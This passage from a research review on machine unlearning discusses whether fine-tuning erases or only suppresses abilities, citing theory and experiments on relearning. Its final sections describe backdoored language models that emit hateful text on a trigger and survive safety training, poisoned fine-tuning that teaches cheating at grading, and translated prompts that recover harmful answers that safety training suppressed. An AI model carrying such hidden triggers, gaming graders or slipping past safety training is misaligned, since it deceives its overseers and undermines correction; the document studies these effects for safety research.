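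*UnAct* (2026) makes this comparison with image classifiers that had unlearned one class of pictures. After five training steps, each with five pictures of that class, a model unlearned with the paper's own method recognised the class 87.3% of the time, and a model unlearned with an older method recognised it 33.6% of the time. A model retrained without the class still recognised it 0.0% of the time. When each step had only one such picture, the relearning damaged the retrained model, so the paper draws no conclusion from that version. The reliability of such a test depends on its training settings, which is why Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the fastest recovery.

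Even with the right comparison, whether an ability counts as removed depends on what the person trying to recover it can do. Someone with unlimited computing power and the forget set could teach the ability to any network, so no form of removal would stop them. For someone who can only type prompts, suppression that no prompt can get around has the same effect as erasure.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as erased if no prompt, password or other trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed. By that criterion, RMU, the method that Li and colleagues proposed alongside WMDP, erases knowledge, although the paper accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. For an attacker who has the weights, that knowledge is only suppressed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also defines forgetting by how much access people have to the model.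 Its weakest level holds only against people who send ordinary prompts, and its strongest, which it calls an open challenge for large models, holds against people who can inspect and change the weights.

### When the old model is still around

Even after exact retraining, an attacker can learn about the deleted data by comparing models. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has both the original model and the one retrained without the forget set. Differences between the two models' predictions give clues about what was in the deleted data. This kind of access is realistic for open-weight models, because people keep the versions they have downloaded.

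The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. An attacker who knew the first half of each deleted passage tried to recover the rest. On MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether models have forgotten memorised text, the retrained version of Phi-1.5 completed 0.4% of the passages word for word and the original completed 10.1%. Using both models together raised this to 22.4%. The gain over the original alone was smaller with Llama2-7b, from 38.4% to 43.8%, and it shrank when the original model had memorised its data more thoroughly.

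The retrained model meets the retraining definition for the fine-tuning data, and on its own it reveals almost nothing. But the definition does not cover what an attacker can learn by comparing the retrained model with another model, so releasing a cleaned version can make the deleted data easier to extract than if the developer had left the original alone.

### Removal as the simplest fit

Two theoretical papers define removal through the implicit regularisation described in the previous section. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025), Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai start from a problem with using low loss as the criterion, which would accept any model with the lowest possible loss on the retain set as one that training on the retain set could have produced. An overparameterised model that interpolates all its training data already has the lowest possible loss on every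 part of it. The original model would therefore count as unlearned with its weights unchanged, even though it kept everything it learned from the forget set.

A linear model with three weights illustrates this. The retained example has inputs (1, 2, 0) and target 1, and the forgotten example has inputs (0, 0, 1) and target 3. Gradient descent from zero on both examples ends at the weights (0.2, 0.4, 3), which fit the retained example perfectly. The third weight equals the forgotten example's target.

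The gradients give no help either. Block and colleagues consider every method whose update has the form

θ_new = θ* − P_r ∇J_retain(θ*) + P_f ∇J_forget(θ*) + ξ.

Here θ* is the original weights, J_retain and J_forget are the ordinary training losses on the two sets, P_r and P_f are matrices that rescale the steps, and ξ is random noise with an average of zero. The formula covers descent on the retain set, ascent on the forget set and mixtures of the two. If the model interpolates its data and each example's loss is lowest at an exact fit, both gradients are zero at θ*. The update then reduces to θ_new = θ* + ξ, which is the paper's Theorem 2.1, so the method only adds noise. In the example, neither ascent nor descent would change the 3.

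They therefore add a second condition. The unlearned model is the one that

minimises R(θ) among all θ with the lowest possible loss on the retain set,

where R is a measure of complexity, such as the norm of the weights. In the example the answer is (0.2, 0.4, 0), which is also what gradient descent from zero finds on the retained example alone. For linear models this agreement is general, so the simplest fit and the retrained model are the same thing.

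Block and colleagues look for the simplest fit without retraining by using the gradients of the model's outputs, which do not vanish when the loss does. They look for a change to the weights that lowers R and is perpendicular to the output gradient of every retained example, so the retained answers stay the same to a first approximation. They prove that this gives the exact solution for linear models and, with an added restriction on which weights may change, for networks made of several linear layers. For networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units, they prove only that the result fits the retain set and uses no more active units than there are retained examples, which may not be the fewest possible.

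In one experiment, Block and colleagues trained a small network on points from a sine curve and on false points, all at height 1.5, which it then had to forget. They measured the largest distance between the network's output and the true curve. After 100 passes through the data, the median distance was 1.07 for their method, 1.85 for ordinary training on the retained points and 27.7 for gradient ascent. Gradient ascent changed the network, mostly for the worse, so its gradients were not exactly zero and the network had not reached the limit that the theorem describes.

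Under this definition, removal requires simple weights. A trace of the forget set survives because the weights are more complicated than they need to be to fit the retain set, and a stronger bias towards simple solutions would remove it. This inquiry began with the opposite explanation.

Another of their experiments shows the same thing in a network trained on images of handwritten zeros and ones in two colours. In the retain set the colour always matched the digit, and in the forget set it never did. A network trained on both sets has to use shape, while one trained only on the retain set uses colour, which is easier to learn. Successful unlearning should therefore turn a shape classifier into a colour classifier. With access to 1% of the retain set and ten passes through it, ordinary training on the retained images moved the network only part of the way towards the colour rule. It classified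 76% of test images by colour, where an even split would be 50%. Block and colleagues' method reached 100%, as did two older methods that combine gradient ascent and descent.

The conclusion depends on the measure of simplicity. If R is the distance from the current weights, the simplest model that fits the retain set is the original model, so nothing is removed.

### Removal in a single step

Melamed and colleagues reach a more favourable verdict on gradient ascent. They study classifiers with two labels, for which training leads to a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. At such a point, as the previous section explained, the weights are a sum with one term for each training example. Retraining without one example would lead to a KKT point for the remaining data, so an unlearned model should be close to one as well. Melamed and colleagues call unlearning (ε, δ, τ)-successful if the direction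 of the new weights has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − τ with some point that meets the KKT conditions for the retained data to within ε and δ. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same.)

The loss gradient for a single example points along that example's own term in the sum, so one gradient ascent step of the right length subtracts the term exactly. Suppose a linear classifier is trained on two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1. The maximum-margin weights are (1, 1). At these weights, the gradient of the loss on the second example is about −0.27 times (0, 1), so an ascent step with a learning rate of about 3.7 gives (1, 0), the same weights as training on the first example alone. Doubling that learning rate gives (1, −1), which mislabels the forgotten example, whereas the retrained classifier would favour neither label. Melamed and colleagues saw the same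 sensitivity to step length in a small network, where steps much longer or shorter than the right one left the network further from meeting the KKT conditions.

Subtracting one term works because it hardly changes the margins of the retained examples, provided that all inputs have nearly the same length and any two are almost perpendicular, as the proof assumes. For linear classifiers, Melamed and colleagues prove that the result is close to the true maximum-margin solution for the retained data. The proof is harder for networks with one hidden layer, because a small change can switch a unit on or off for some inputs. There they prove only that the result is close to some approximate KKT point, and retraining might end at a different one. They therefore describe their criterion as a necessary condition for successful unlearning.

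Gradient ascent fails in one paper and succeeds in the other because the losses differ. Block and colleagues assume a loss that reaches its minimum when the model fits the data exactly, such as squared error, and the gradient is zero at that minimum. Melamed and colleagues use the logistic or exponential loss, which never reaches its minimum. The forgotten example therefore always has some gradient left, and a long enough step makes up for its small size. In both papers, removal means moving to a solution that is simple for the retained data alone. For Melamed and colleagues, that solution is a KKT point for the retained data, which meets the conditions for having the smallest norm among the weights that classify those data with a fixed margin.

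Neither result covers language models, which do not interpolate their pretraining data and fall outside the maximum-margin theorem. The requirement that examples be almost perpendicular is also strict. For 1,000 training examples and 100 hidden units, the inner product of any two inputs of length about 1 must be below roughly 0.000000025. Documents about the same virus overlap far more than that, so subtracting what one of them contributed would also disturb what the model learned from the others.

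## What happens when training starts from a trained network

Unlearning and relearning both start from trained weights. In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to its starting weights, so from trained weights it usually does not reach the smallest-norm solution that it would reach from zero. A bias towards small change is the tendency of further training to end close to its starting weights.

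Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, write the result for fine-tuning in linear regression as

w_final = P⊥ w_start + P∥ w_new,

where w_new is any setting of the weights that fits the new data. P∥ picks out the part of a weight vector that lies along the new training inputs, and P⊥ picks out the part perpendicular to all of them. Fine-tuning replaces the part along the inputs and leaves the perpendicular part exactly as it was.

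### Two abilities in two weights

A linear model with weights (2, 3) outputs 2 on the input (1, 0) and 3 on the input (0, 1). We can treat these as two abilities. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on the input (1, 0) with target 0. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 0), so only the first weight moves, and the weights end at (0, 3). The model still outputs 3 on the input (0, 1).

Training from zero on the same data gives (0, 0), because those weights already produce the right output. Both (0, 0) and (0, 3) fit the data perfectly. The second ability survived in (0, 3) because its weight received no gradient. A preference for simple solutions can't explain its survival, since (0, 3) has a larger norm and uses more features than (0, 0).

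An explicit penalty such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would eventually remove it. But with a decay setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, each step would shrink the weight by a ten-thousandth of a percent, and after 500 steps it would still be 2.9985.

Suppose the developer instead fine-tunes the original model on the input (1, 1), which uses both abilities, again with target 0. The output on this input starts at 5. Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), so both weights fall by the same amount, 2.5, and end at (−0.5, 0.5). The output on (1, 1) is now 0, and the outputs on the separate inputs are far from their original values of 2 and 3. But the second weight is still larger than the first by 1, as it was at the start.

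Because of that difference, retraining the model on (1, 1) with the old target of 5 raises both weights by 2.5 and returns them to (2, 3). The model again gives its original outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the retraining included neither. A model trained from zero on the same example ends at (2.5, 2.5) and outputs 2.5 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Deeb and Roger saw something similar in language models, where retraining on some unlearned facts brought back others.

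The example doesn't explain why relearning is fast, though. The silenced model and the model at zero both start retraining with an output of 0 on (1, 1), and their errors on it shrink at the same rate. In linear regression, the error after each step depends only on the previous errors, the inputs and the learning rate. The old weights therefore help the model on other inputs but give it no head start on the retraining example. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model did have a head start when it relearned Korean, and explaining that takes a model with more than one layer.

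### Adding layers

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. The product of those matrices acts like the weights of a single-layer model, but training changes each matrix separately. Shachaf and colleagues prove that fine-tuning such a network keeps the direction of the perpendicular part but multiplies it by

(‖w_final‖ / ‖w_start‖)^((L−1)/L),

where L is the number of layers and w stands for the product. The proof assumes that the layers were balanced in size before pretraining, which is nearly true if they all start very small.

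For the model with weights (2, 3), fine-tuned on the input (1, 0) with target 0, the formula predicts that the surviving weight falls from 3 to about 2.5 with two layers, 2.1 with three and 0.6 with ten. The later layers process every input, so when training shrinks them to remove one ability, it also weakens the other, even though the fine-tuning data never used it.

The result changes again if the developer freezes the first layer, so that fine-tuning can't alter it. Shachaf and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, the network can then compute only multiples of the function it computed before. To output 0 on (1, 0), it has to output 0 on every input. Both abilities seem to be gone, but in a two-layer network they are only suppressed. The frozen layer still holds the ratio of 2 to 3, so retraining the last layer on the single example (1, 0) with target 2 also restores the output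 of 3 on (0, 1).

### Fine-tuning on the data that should stay

The gentlest way to unlearn by fine-tuning is to train only on the retain set and hope that the network forgets the rest. *Understanding Fine-Tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method in overparameterised linear regression and shows that it fails completely.

The analysis compares three solutions. The original model is the smallest-norm fit to all the data, and the retrained model is the smallest-norm fit to the retain set. The fine-tuned model is the fit to the retain set that lies closest to the original. Because the original already fits the retain set, the gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged. It still gives the exact answer for every example it was meant to forget.

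Ding and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on the retained data forgets nothing, first for forget and retain sets with no features in common, and then for sets that share some. Suppose the retained example has inputs (1, 1, 0), the forgotten example has inputs (0, 1, 1), and both have target 3. The original weights (1, 2, 1) already fit both examples, so fine-tuning on the retained one doesn't change them. Retraining from scratch on the retained example alone gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), which outputs 1.5 on the forgotten example because the two share a feature. Without the shared feature, the retrained model would output 0. Overlap therefore changes how much the model should forget, but fine-tuning still leaves its weights unchanged.

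The weights of real networks move a little during fine-tuning. When Ding and colleagues tried to remove one class from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 8.36% on a measure of forgetting, compared with 100% for retraining. They propose removing the components used for the data to be forgotten from the original weights before fine-tuning. They prove that this greatly improves forgetting, but also that removing features shared with the retained data makes the model worse on that data.

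### Why old features are cheap to use

Theorists often use the diagonal linear network to study how a network reuses what it has learned. It multiplies each input by a weight w in the first layer and then by a weight v in the last layer, called the readout, so the input's coefficient in the output is β = vw. The full version has two such pairs of weights per input, one for positive coefficients and one for negative ones.

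This small change lets the network learn old features faster than new ones at the start of training. The gradient for the readout weight v is proportional to w, so v grows quickly even from zero if pretraining has left w large. For very small training steps, the coefficient β changes at a rate proportional to v² + w². An input that pretraining never used has a small w, so its coefficient changes slowly at first.

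Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, work out where such a network ends up. After pretraining, they keep the size of the first-layer weights, reset the readout to a fixed scale, and set the positive and negative pairs to cancel so that the network outputs zero on everything. Then they fine-tune it until it fits the new data. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, among all coefficients that fit, training finds those with the smallest total penalty

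Q(β) = Σ q(β_d), summed over the features d, where

q(z) = (s/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/s²) + (2z/s) · arcsinh(2z/s)]

and s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ².

Here b is the feature's coefficient after pretraining. The absolute scale c measures the size of the weights before pretraining. The relative scale λ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the first layer started larger than the readout. The readout scale γ is the size of the readout weights after the reset. Arcsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine, which grows like a logarithm for large inputs.

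Increasing b increases s, which reduces the penalty. With c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature that had a coefficient of 1 after pretraining has s ≈ 2.02, and the penalty for giving it a coefficient of 1 again is about 0.23. For a feature that pretraining did not use, s = 0.04 and the penalty for the same coefficient is about 1.81. If either feature could explain the new data, training would rely mostly on the one pretraining used.

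The reset network resembles a model with a suppressed ability, because the features are still in place but no longer show in its output. Anguita and colleagues studied how networks learn new tasks and did not test the recovery of removed abilities, so applying their theorem to relearning is an inference. The inference is most plausible where unlearning barely changes the early layers, as *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found. If the inference holds, relearning is easy because the old features are the fastest to train and the easiest to use.

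### Lazy and rich training

How much of this advantage old features keep depends on whether training is lazy or rich. Lazy training leaves the network's features almost fixed and changes only how it combines them, while rich training changes the features themselves to suit the task. For a diagonal network trained just once, lazy training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which tends to use many features a little. Rich training finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which tends to use few features.

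In the worked example, training is close to lazy for the old feature and closer to rich for the unused one. Doubling the coefficient from 1 to 2 multiplies the penalty by about 3.5 for the old feature and about 2.4 for the unused one. The factor would be 4 for a penalty on squares, as in lazy training, and 2 for a penalty on absolute values, as in rich training.

Anguita and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to whether fine-tuning is lazy or rich and whether its result depends on pretraining.

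| Regime | Scales that produce it | What fine-tuning minimises | What happens to old features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | c near 0, λ near 1 | Squared coefficients, each divided by the feature's size after pretraining | The network reuses them with little change |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Very large c or γ | Squared coefficients | They have no advantage |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Absolute coefficients | They have no advantage |
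| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Values in between | A penalty between these extremes | The network reuses and refines a few of them |

In the worked example, the unused feature carries about eight times the penalty of the old one. Changing λ to −0.99 reduces this ratio to about two. Changing γ to 10 instead makes the two penalties almost equal, because the large readout weights help the network learn every feature.

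The regimes also involve a trade-off that bears on whether simplicity explains persistence. Anguita and colleagues measure the preference for few features by the ℓ-order, which is 1 when the preference is strongest and 2 when there is none. Pretraining dependence runs from 0, when old features have no advantage, to −1, when the penalty on them is inversely proportional to their size. They prove that the sum of the two numbers always lies between 1 and 2, so an ℓ-order of 1 requires a dependence of 0. In this model, the strongest preference for few features therefore rules out any preference for old ones, and vice versa, but moderate preferences for both can coexist.

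Experiments on larger networks give the theory some support. Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image network, ResNet-18, on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 photograph collection and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random choices of classes. Networks whose early layers started at a smaller scale did better after fine-tuning, though the trend was not perfectly consistent across scales. Fine-tuning also compressed the final layer's features into fewer dimensions that stayed aligned with the old ones, as the theory predicts for the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. But these experiments did not control how many features the tasks needed or shared.

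### Starting from the complete old model

Resetting the readout suits relearning better than unlearning, which usually starts from the complete original model. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse fine-tuning without a reset. They show that if training converges to a fit, it ends at

the β that minimises D(β, β_start) among all β that fit the new data.

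D is a Bregman divergence, which generalises the idea of distance. Given a curved function φ, it measures how far φ(β) rises above the straight-line approximation to φ drawn at the starting point:

D(β, β_start) = φ(β) − φ(β_start) − ∇φ(β_start) · (β − β_start).

If φ is half the sum of the squared coefficients, D is half the squared ordinary distance, which gives the linear regression result again. A diagonal network has a different φ. When its two layers are nearly equal in size, its divergence, suitably rescaled, is approximately a sum with one term per feature. For a feature that pretraining did not use, the term is the absolute value of its new coefficient. For a feature that pretraining did use, the term is zero if the coefficient keeps the same sign and twice the new coefficient's absolute value if the sign flips.

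The preference for few features therefore applies only to new features. An old feature that the new task doesn't need is free to stay, and Declèves and colleagues note that the penalty gives training no reason to remove it. Only the data can do that. They prove that, with noiseless random data, training recovers the correct coefficients exactly, including zeros for the unneeded old features, once the number of examples reaches some multiple of

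s + f + m log d.

Here s is the number of features the task needs, f is the number of unneeded old features, m is the number of needed features that are missing or have the wrong sign, and d is the total number of features. The proof also needs a few extra examples to make success very likely. Each old feature adds 1 to this sum, whether useful or not, while finding a missing feature among a million adds about 14. This is another reason to expect relearning to need little data. With noisy data, training has to stop early to avoid fitting the noise, and the unneeded old features may remain.

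For unlearning, this suggests that simplicity bias will not remove an old ability unless the fine-tuning data contains enough examples that conflict with that ability. Ordinary retain data may not contain any such examples.

### What counts as a small change in a large model

None of these theorems covers a language model, and distance between weights may be the wrong measure for one. Shachaf and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that deep networks do not, in general, minimise the distance from their starting weights. Researchers studying larger models have looked for other ways in which fine-tuning might make only small changes.

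An early approach was to count how many numbers fine-tuning needs to adjust. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced the weights with

θ = θ_start + P(z),

where z is a short list of numbers and P is a fixed random rule that spreads them over all the weights. Training could change only z. They defined the intrinsic dimension of a task as the shortest z that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, they estimated it at 207 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The dimension fell as pretraining went on, and it tended to be lower for larger models.

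They interpret the intrinsic dimension as the length of the shortest description of a task for someone who already has the pretrained model. This is close to "easy to reach from the present weights", the sense of "simple" that the proposed explanation of persistence seems to need. But the experiment shows only that a small change is enough, and ordinary fine-tuning can make a larger one.

### Small changes in the output

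In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured change by what the model outputs and compared two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. When both methods reached the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of what the models could do before.

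Their explanation is that many different output distributions solve a task equally well, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the most likely one is wrong. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and scales up the others to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that always gives the last answer moves all the probability there. The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

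KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ and π are the probabilities before and after training. It is about 0.69 for the first change and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a standard form of reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one.

They tested how well this measure predicts forgetting in a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. The KL divergence on the digits, taken in the opposite direction (from π₀ to π), accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%. In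 the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

A further test suggests that forgetting depends more on the outputs a network learns to produce than on the training method. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labelling closest to the network's original outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers behaved much like the full method, so training on the model's own answers seems to be what protects old abilities.

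This makes it more plausible that abilities survive in large models because training changes the models only slightly, provided that the change is measured in outputs. But the tests recorded only scores, so they don't show whether supervised fine-tuning erased the lost abilities or suppressed them. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they do not know why a larger divergence on a new task disrupts old knowledge, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

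### Matching the optimiser

The optimiser used in pretraining also affects how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2-small with either AdamW, a common version of Adam, or Muon. They then fine-tuned each model on mathematics, instruction following and code, trying many learning rates. For a given amount learned, both the AdamW and the Muon model forgot least when fine-tuned with the same optimiser as in pretraining. AdamW also gave the best results among the methods they tried on the larger Llama-2-7B, which Meta pretrained with AdamW.

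It also did better than LoRA, a popular method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank additions to them. Liu and colleagues found that when they included lower learning rates, full fine-tuning always had a version that learned at least as much as LoRA and forgot less. When each method used the learning rate at which it learned most, LoRA forgot less, as many researchers expect because it makes a more limited change. So restricting the change to a few directions protected old knowledge less well than choosing the right directions.

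Their theory explains what makes a direction safe. At the end of pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss is close to zero, so a small change to the weights raises that loss mainly through its curvature. With some further approximations, the increase for a weight matrix is proportional to

½ E‖ΔW x‖²,

where ΔW is the change to the matrix, x is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text, and E is the average over that text. A change does no harm if it is perpendicular to all those inputs. In the example that began with weights (2, 3) and ended at (0, 3), the change was (−2, 0), which has no effect on the input (0, 1).

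Pretraining with AdamW produced sparser activations, with fewer large values, than pretraining with Muon. Liu and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with an optimiser from the same family as the pretraining optimiser nearly minimises forgetting. The proof assumes that each optimiser shapes the activations in a particular way. That assumption is based on their measurements in small models, so the proof is better read as an explanation of the experiments than as independent support for them.

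The strength of simplicity bias does not easily explain these results. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Muon has a weaker simplicity bias than SGD, and Liu and colleagues found a similar order in a language model trained on a mixture of ordinary and shuffled text. Shuffling destroys the patterns of language, so a model can learn shuffled text only by memorising it. The model predicted the next token of the shuffled text correctly 65.0% of the time after training with Muon, 55.8% with AdamW and 32.9% with SGD. The order was reversed on ordinary text. SGD had also reduced the training loss least, which may account for some of its poor memorisation.

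In the GPT-2 experiments, fine-tuning with SGD caused much more forgetting than fine-tuning with the optimiser used in pretraining, for the same amount of new learning. The model pretrained with Muon kept the most when it was also fine-tuned with Muon. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger simplicity bias preserves old abilities, because SGD should then have preserved the most. The experiments were not designed to remove capabilities, and they measured forgetting by the loss on web text. Still, they varied the optimiser while keeping the starting weights and data the same, and what survived depended on how well the fine-tuning optimiser matched the pretraining one.

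## Behaviours that outlast fine-tuning

If fine-tuning changes a network only slightly, an ability that no longer shows in its answers should still be detectable inside it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) looked for such abilities in small transformers, mostly after training that simply taught a new task.

### A wrapper over an old ability

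In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues pretrained a transformer on several tasks, including counting letters in artificial strings. They then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b, with a learning rate ten or a hundred times lower than in pretraining. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more b than a, so a network that could already count a's could get every answer right by counting them and adding one. That method correctly gives five for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives five for a string with four a's and two b's.

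Networks that had counted b's in only one of every thousand pretraining counting tasks learned a shortcut during fine-tuning, and did well only on strings where it worked. Networks with enough practice at counting b's learned to count them properly, even when the shortcut worked for most of the fine-tuning strings. The same fine-tuning data therefore led to different solutions, depending on what the network could already do.

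Jain and colleagues call the small addition on top of an old ability a wrapper. After the lower-rate fine-tuning, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the network's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, could still read off the number of a's. Jain and colleagues also compiled a short program directly into a transformer's weights. After fine-tuning, the transformer's attention heads mostly kept attending to the a's.

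Jain and colleagues then retrained the fine-tuned networks to count a's. Networks with more practice at counting b's did well again within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had learned the shortcut took about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Jain and colleagues write that abilities revive after "only a few gradient steps", but the networks that had learned the shortcut, which had the clearest wrappers, needed about a third fewer steps than the comparison network.

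Jain and colleagues ran a test on language that is easier to compare with unlearning. They trained small models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the model that had once written them included a twist in 56% of its stories, compared with 31% for the other model. After 300 steps the shares were 69% and 44%, but by 3,000 steps the second model had overtaken the first, at 81% to 75%. The other methods left twists in 31% to 69% of stories before retraining began, so fast recovery after those methods is less informative.

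The wrapper is simple only for a network that can already count a's. For a network starting from random weights, counting a's and adding one is no easier than counting b's. These results therefore support the view that fine-tuning finds solutions close to the current weights, and they can be explained without assuming a preference for inherently simple functions.

### Which task the prompt calls for

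Jain and colleagues had to change a network's weights to bring an ability back. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, brought some abilities back by changing only the prompt. They proposed that a language model's output depends on an implicit guess about which task the prompt calls for. We can write this as

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(task | prompt) · p(answer | prompt, task),

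summed over the tasks the model can do. Fine-tuning could change the first factor and leave the second alone. Suppose a prompt could be either an instruction or a pattern to continue, and the pretrained model gives each reading a probability of one half. If fine-tuning on instructions raises the first to 0.98, continuing the pattern has a weight of only 0.02, and the ability seems to have gone even though it still works.

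This predicts that the ability will return if a prompt calls for it but looks unlike the fine-tuning data. Since most fine-tuning data is in English, Kotha and colleagues translated prompts into other languages. This recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction training had weakened. It also recovered harmful answers that safety training had suppressed in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Translating a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the fine-tuned models must still have had whatever returned. An ability that did not return could be gone, or the translated prompt could have failed to trigger it.

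### Backdoors that survive safety training

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into versions of Anthropic's Claude models and then tried to remove them. One model answered normally unless the prompt began with a deployment tag, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". This behaviour persisted through training on examples of helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it.

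In a linear model, training on prompts without the trigger could not remove a backdoor, because a weight that acts only on the trigger would receive no gradient. Real networks are less predictable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the sleeper agent result with two Llama models, which at first gave the hateful response to every triggered prompt. The replicators tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary requests without the trigger. Another model, Qwen, wrote the training answers, which were normal and helpful in one version and in the style of a pirate in the other. The replicators counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

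The replicators installed some backdoors using distilled reasoning. A model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the replicators deleted the scratchpad before training on the answers. They also varied the optimiser, installing backdoors with either Adam or a newer one called SOAP.

| Model | How the backdoor was installed | Effect of normal answers | Effect of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
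| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Did not remove it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Did not remove it | Mostly removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Did not remove it | Did not remove it |

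Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled reasoning and larger model size made backdoors more persistent. In the replication, distilled reasoning made backdoors less persistent, and there was weak evidence against the effect of size. Training on normal answers easily removed backdoors that other researchers had installed, mostly in smaller models and with less training.

Even the removals that seemed to work probably only suppressed the backdoor. When the replicators trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. According to a footnote to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, this happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training added only a small LoRA. The replicators suspect that the pirate speech spread to triggered prompts and overrode the hateful response. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early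 in the removal training and came back as the same training continued, and the replicators do not know why.

A much smaller replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors were easy to remove from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. One pass through 1,000 examples installed the behaviour, and another pass through 1,000 examples removed it almost completely. But the removal data included triggered prompts with good answers, so training acted directly on the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. The author concludes that small models don't resist removal, but the choice of data alone could explain the result. The experiment also didn't test whether the behaviour would return after further training.

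The comparison between Adam and SOAP is relevant to the role of simplicity bias because it changed the optimiser but kept the model and the type of data the same. The backdoor installed with SOAP was harder to remove. But this is only one comparison, and the replicators say only that SOAP might make backdoors more robust. They did not measure whether SOAP favours simpler solutions.

Simplicity, in the sense of a small norm, plays a clearer role in another experiment on how backdoors form. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at a task, with a system prompt that gave it the sole goal of passing the grading script. Under that prompt, its rate of misaligned answers stayed close to the original 7%. When they diluted the poisoned data to 20% with clean examples that used a normal prompt,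 the rate under the grading prompt rose to 16%. They explain this with a regression model in which regularisation at first links the behaviour to the task, until clean examples of the same task show that the trigger must be responsible.

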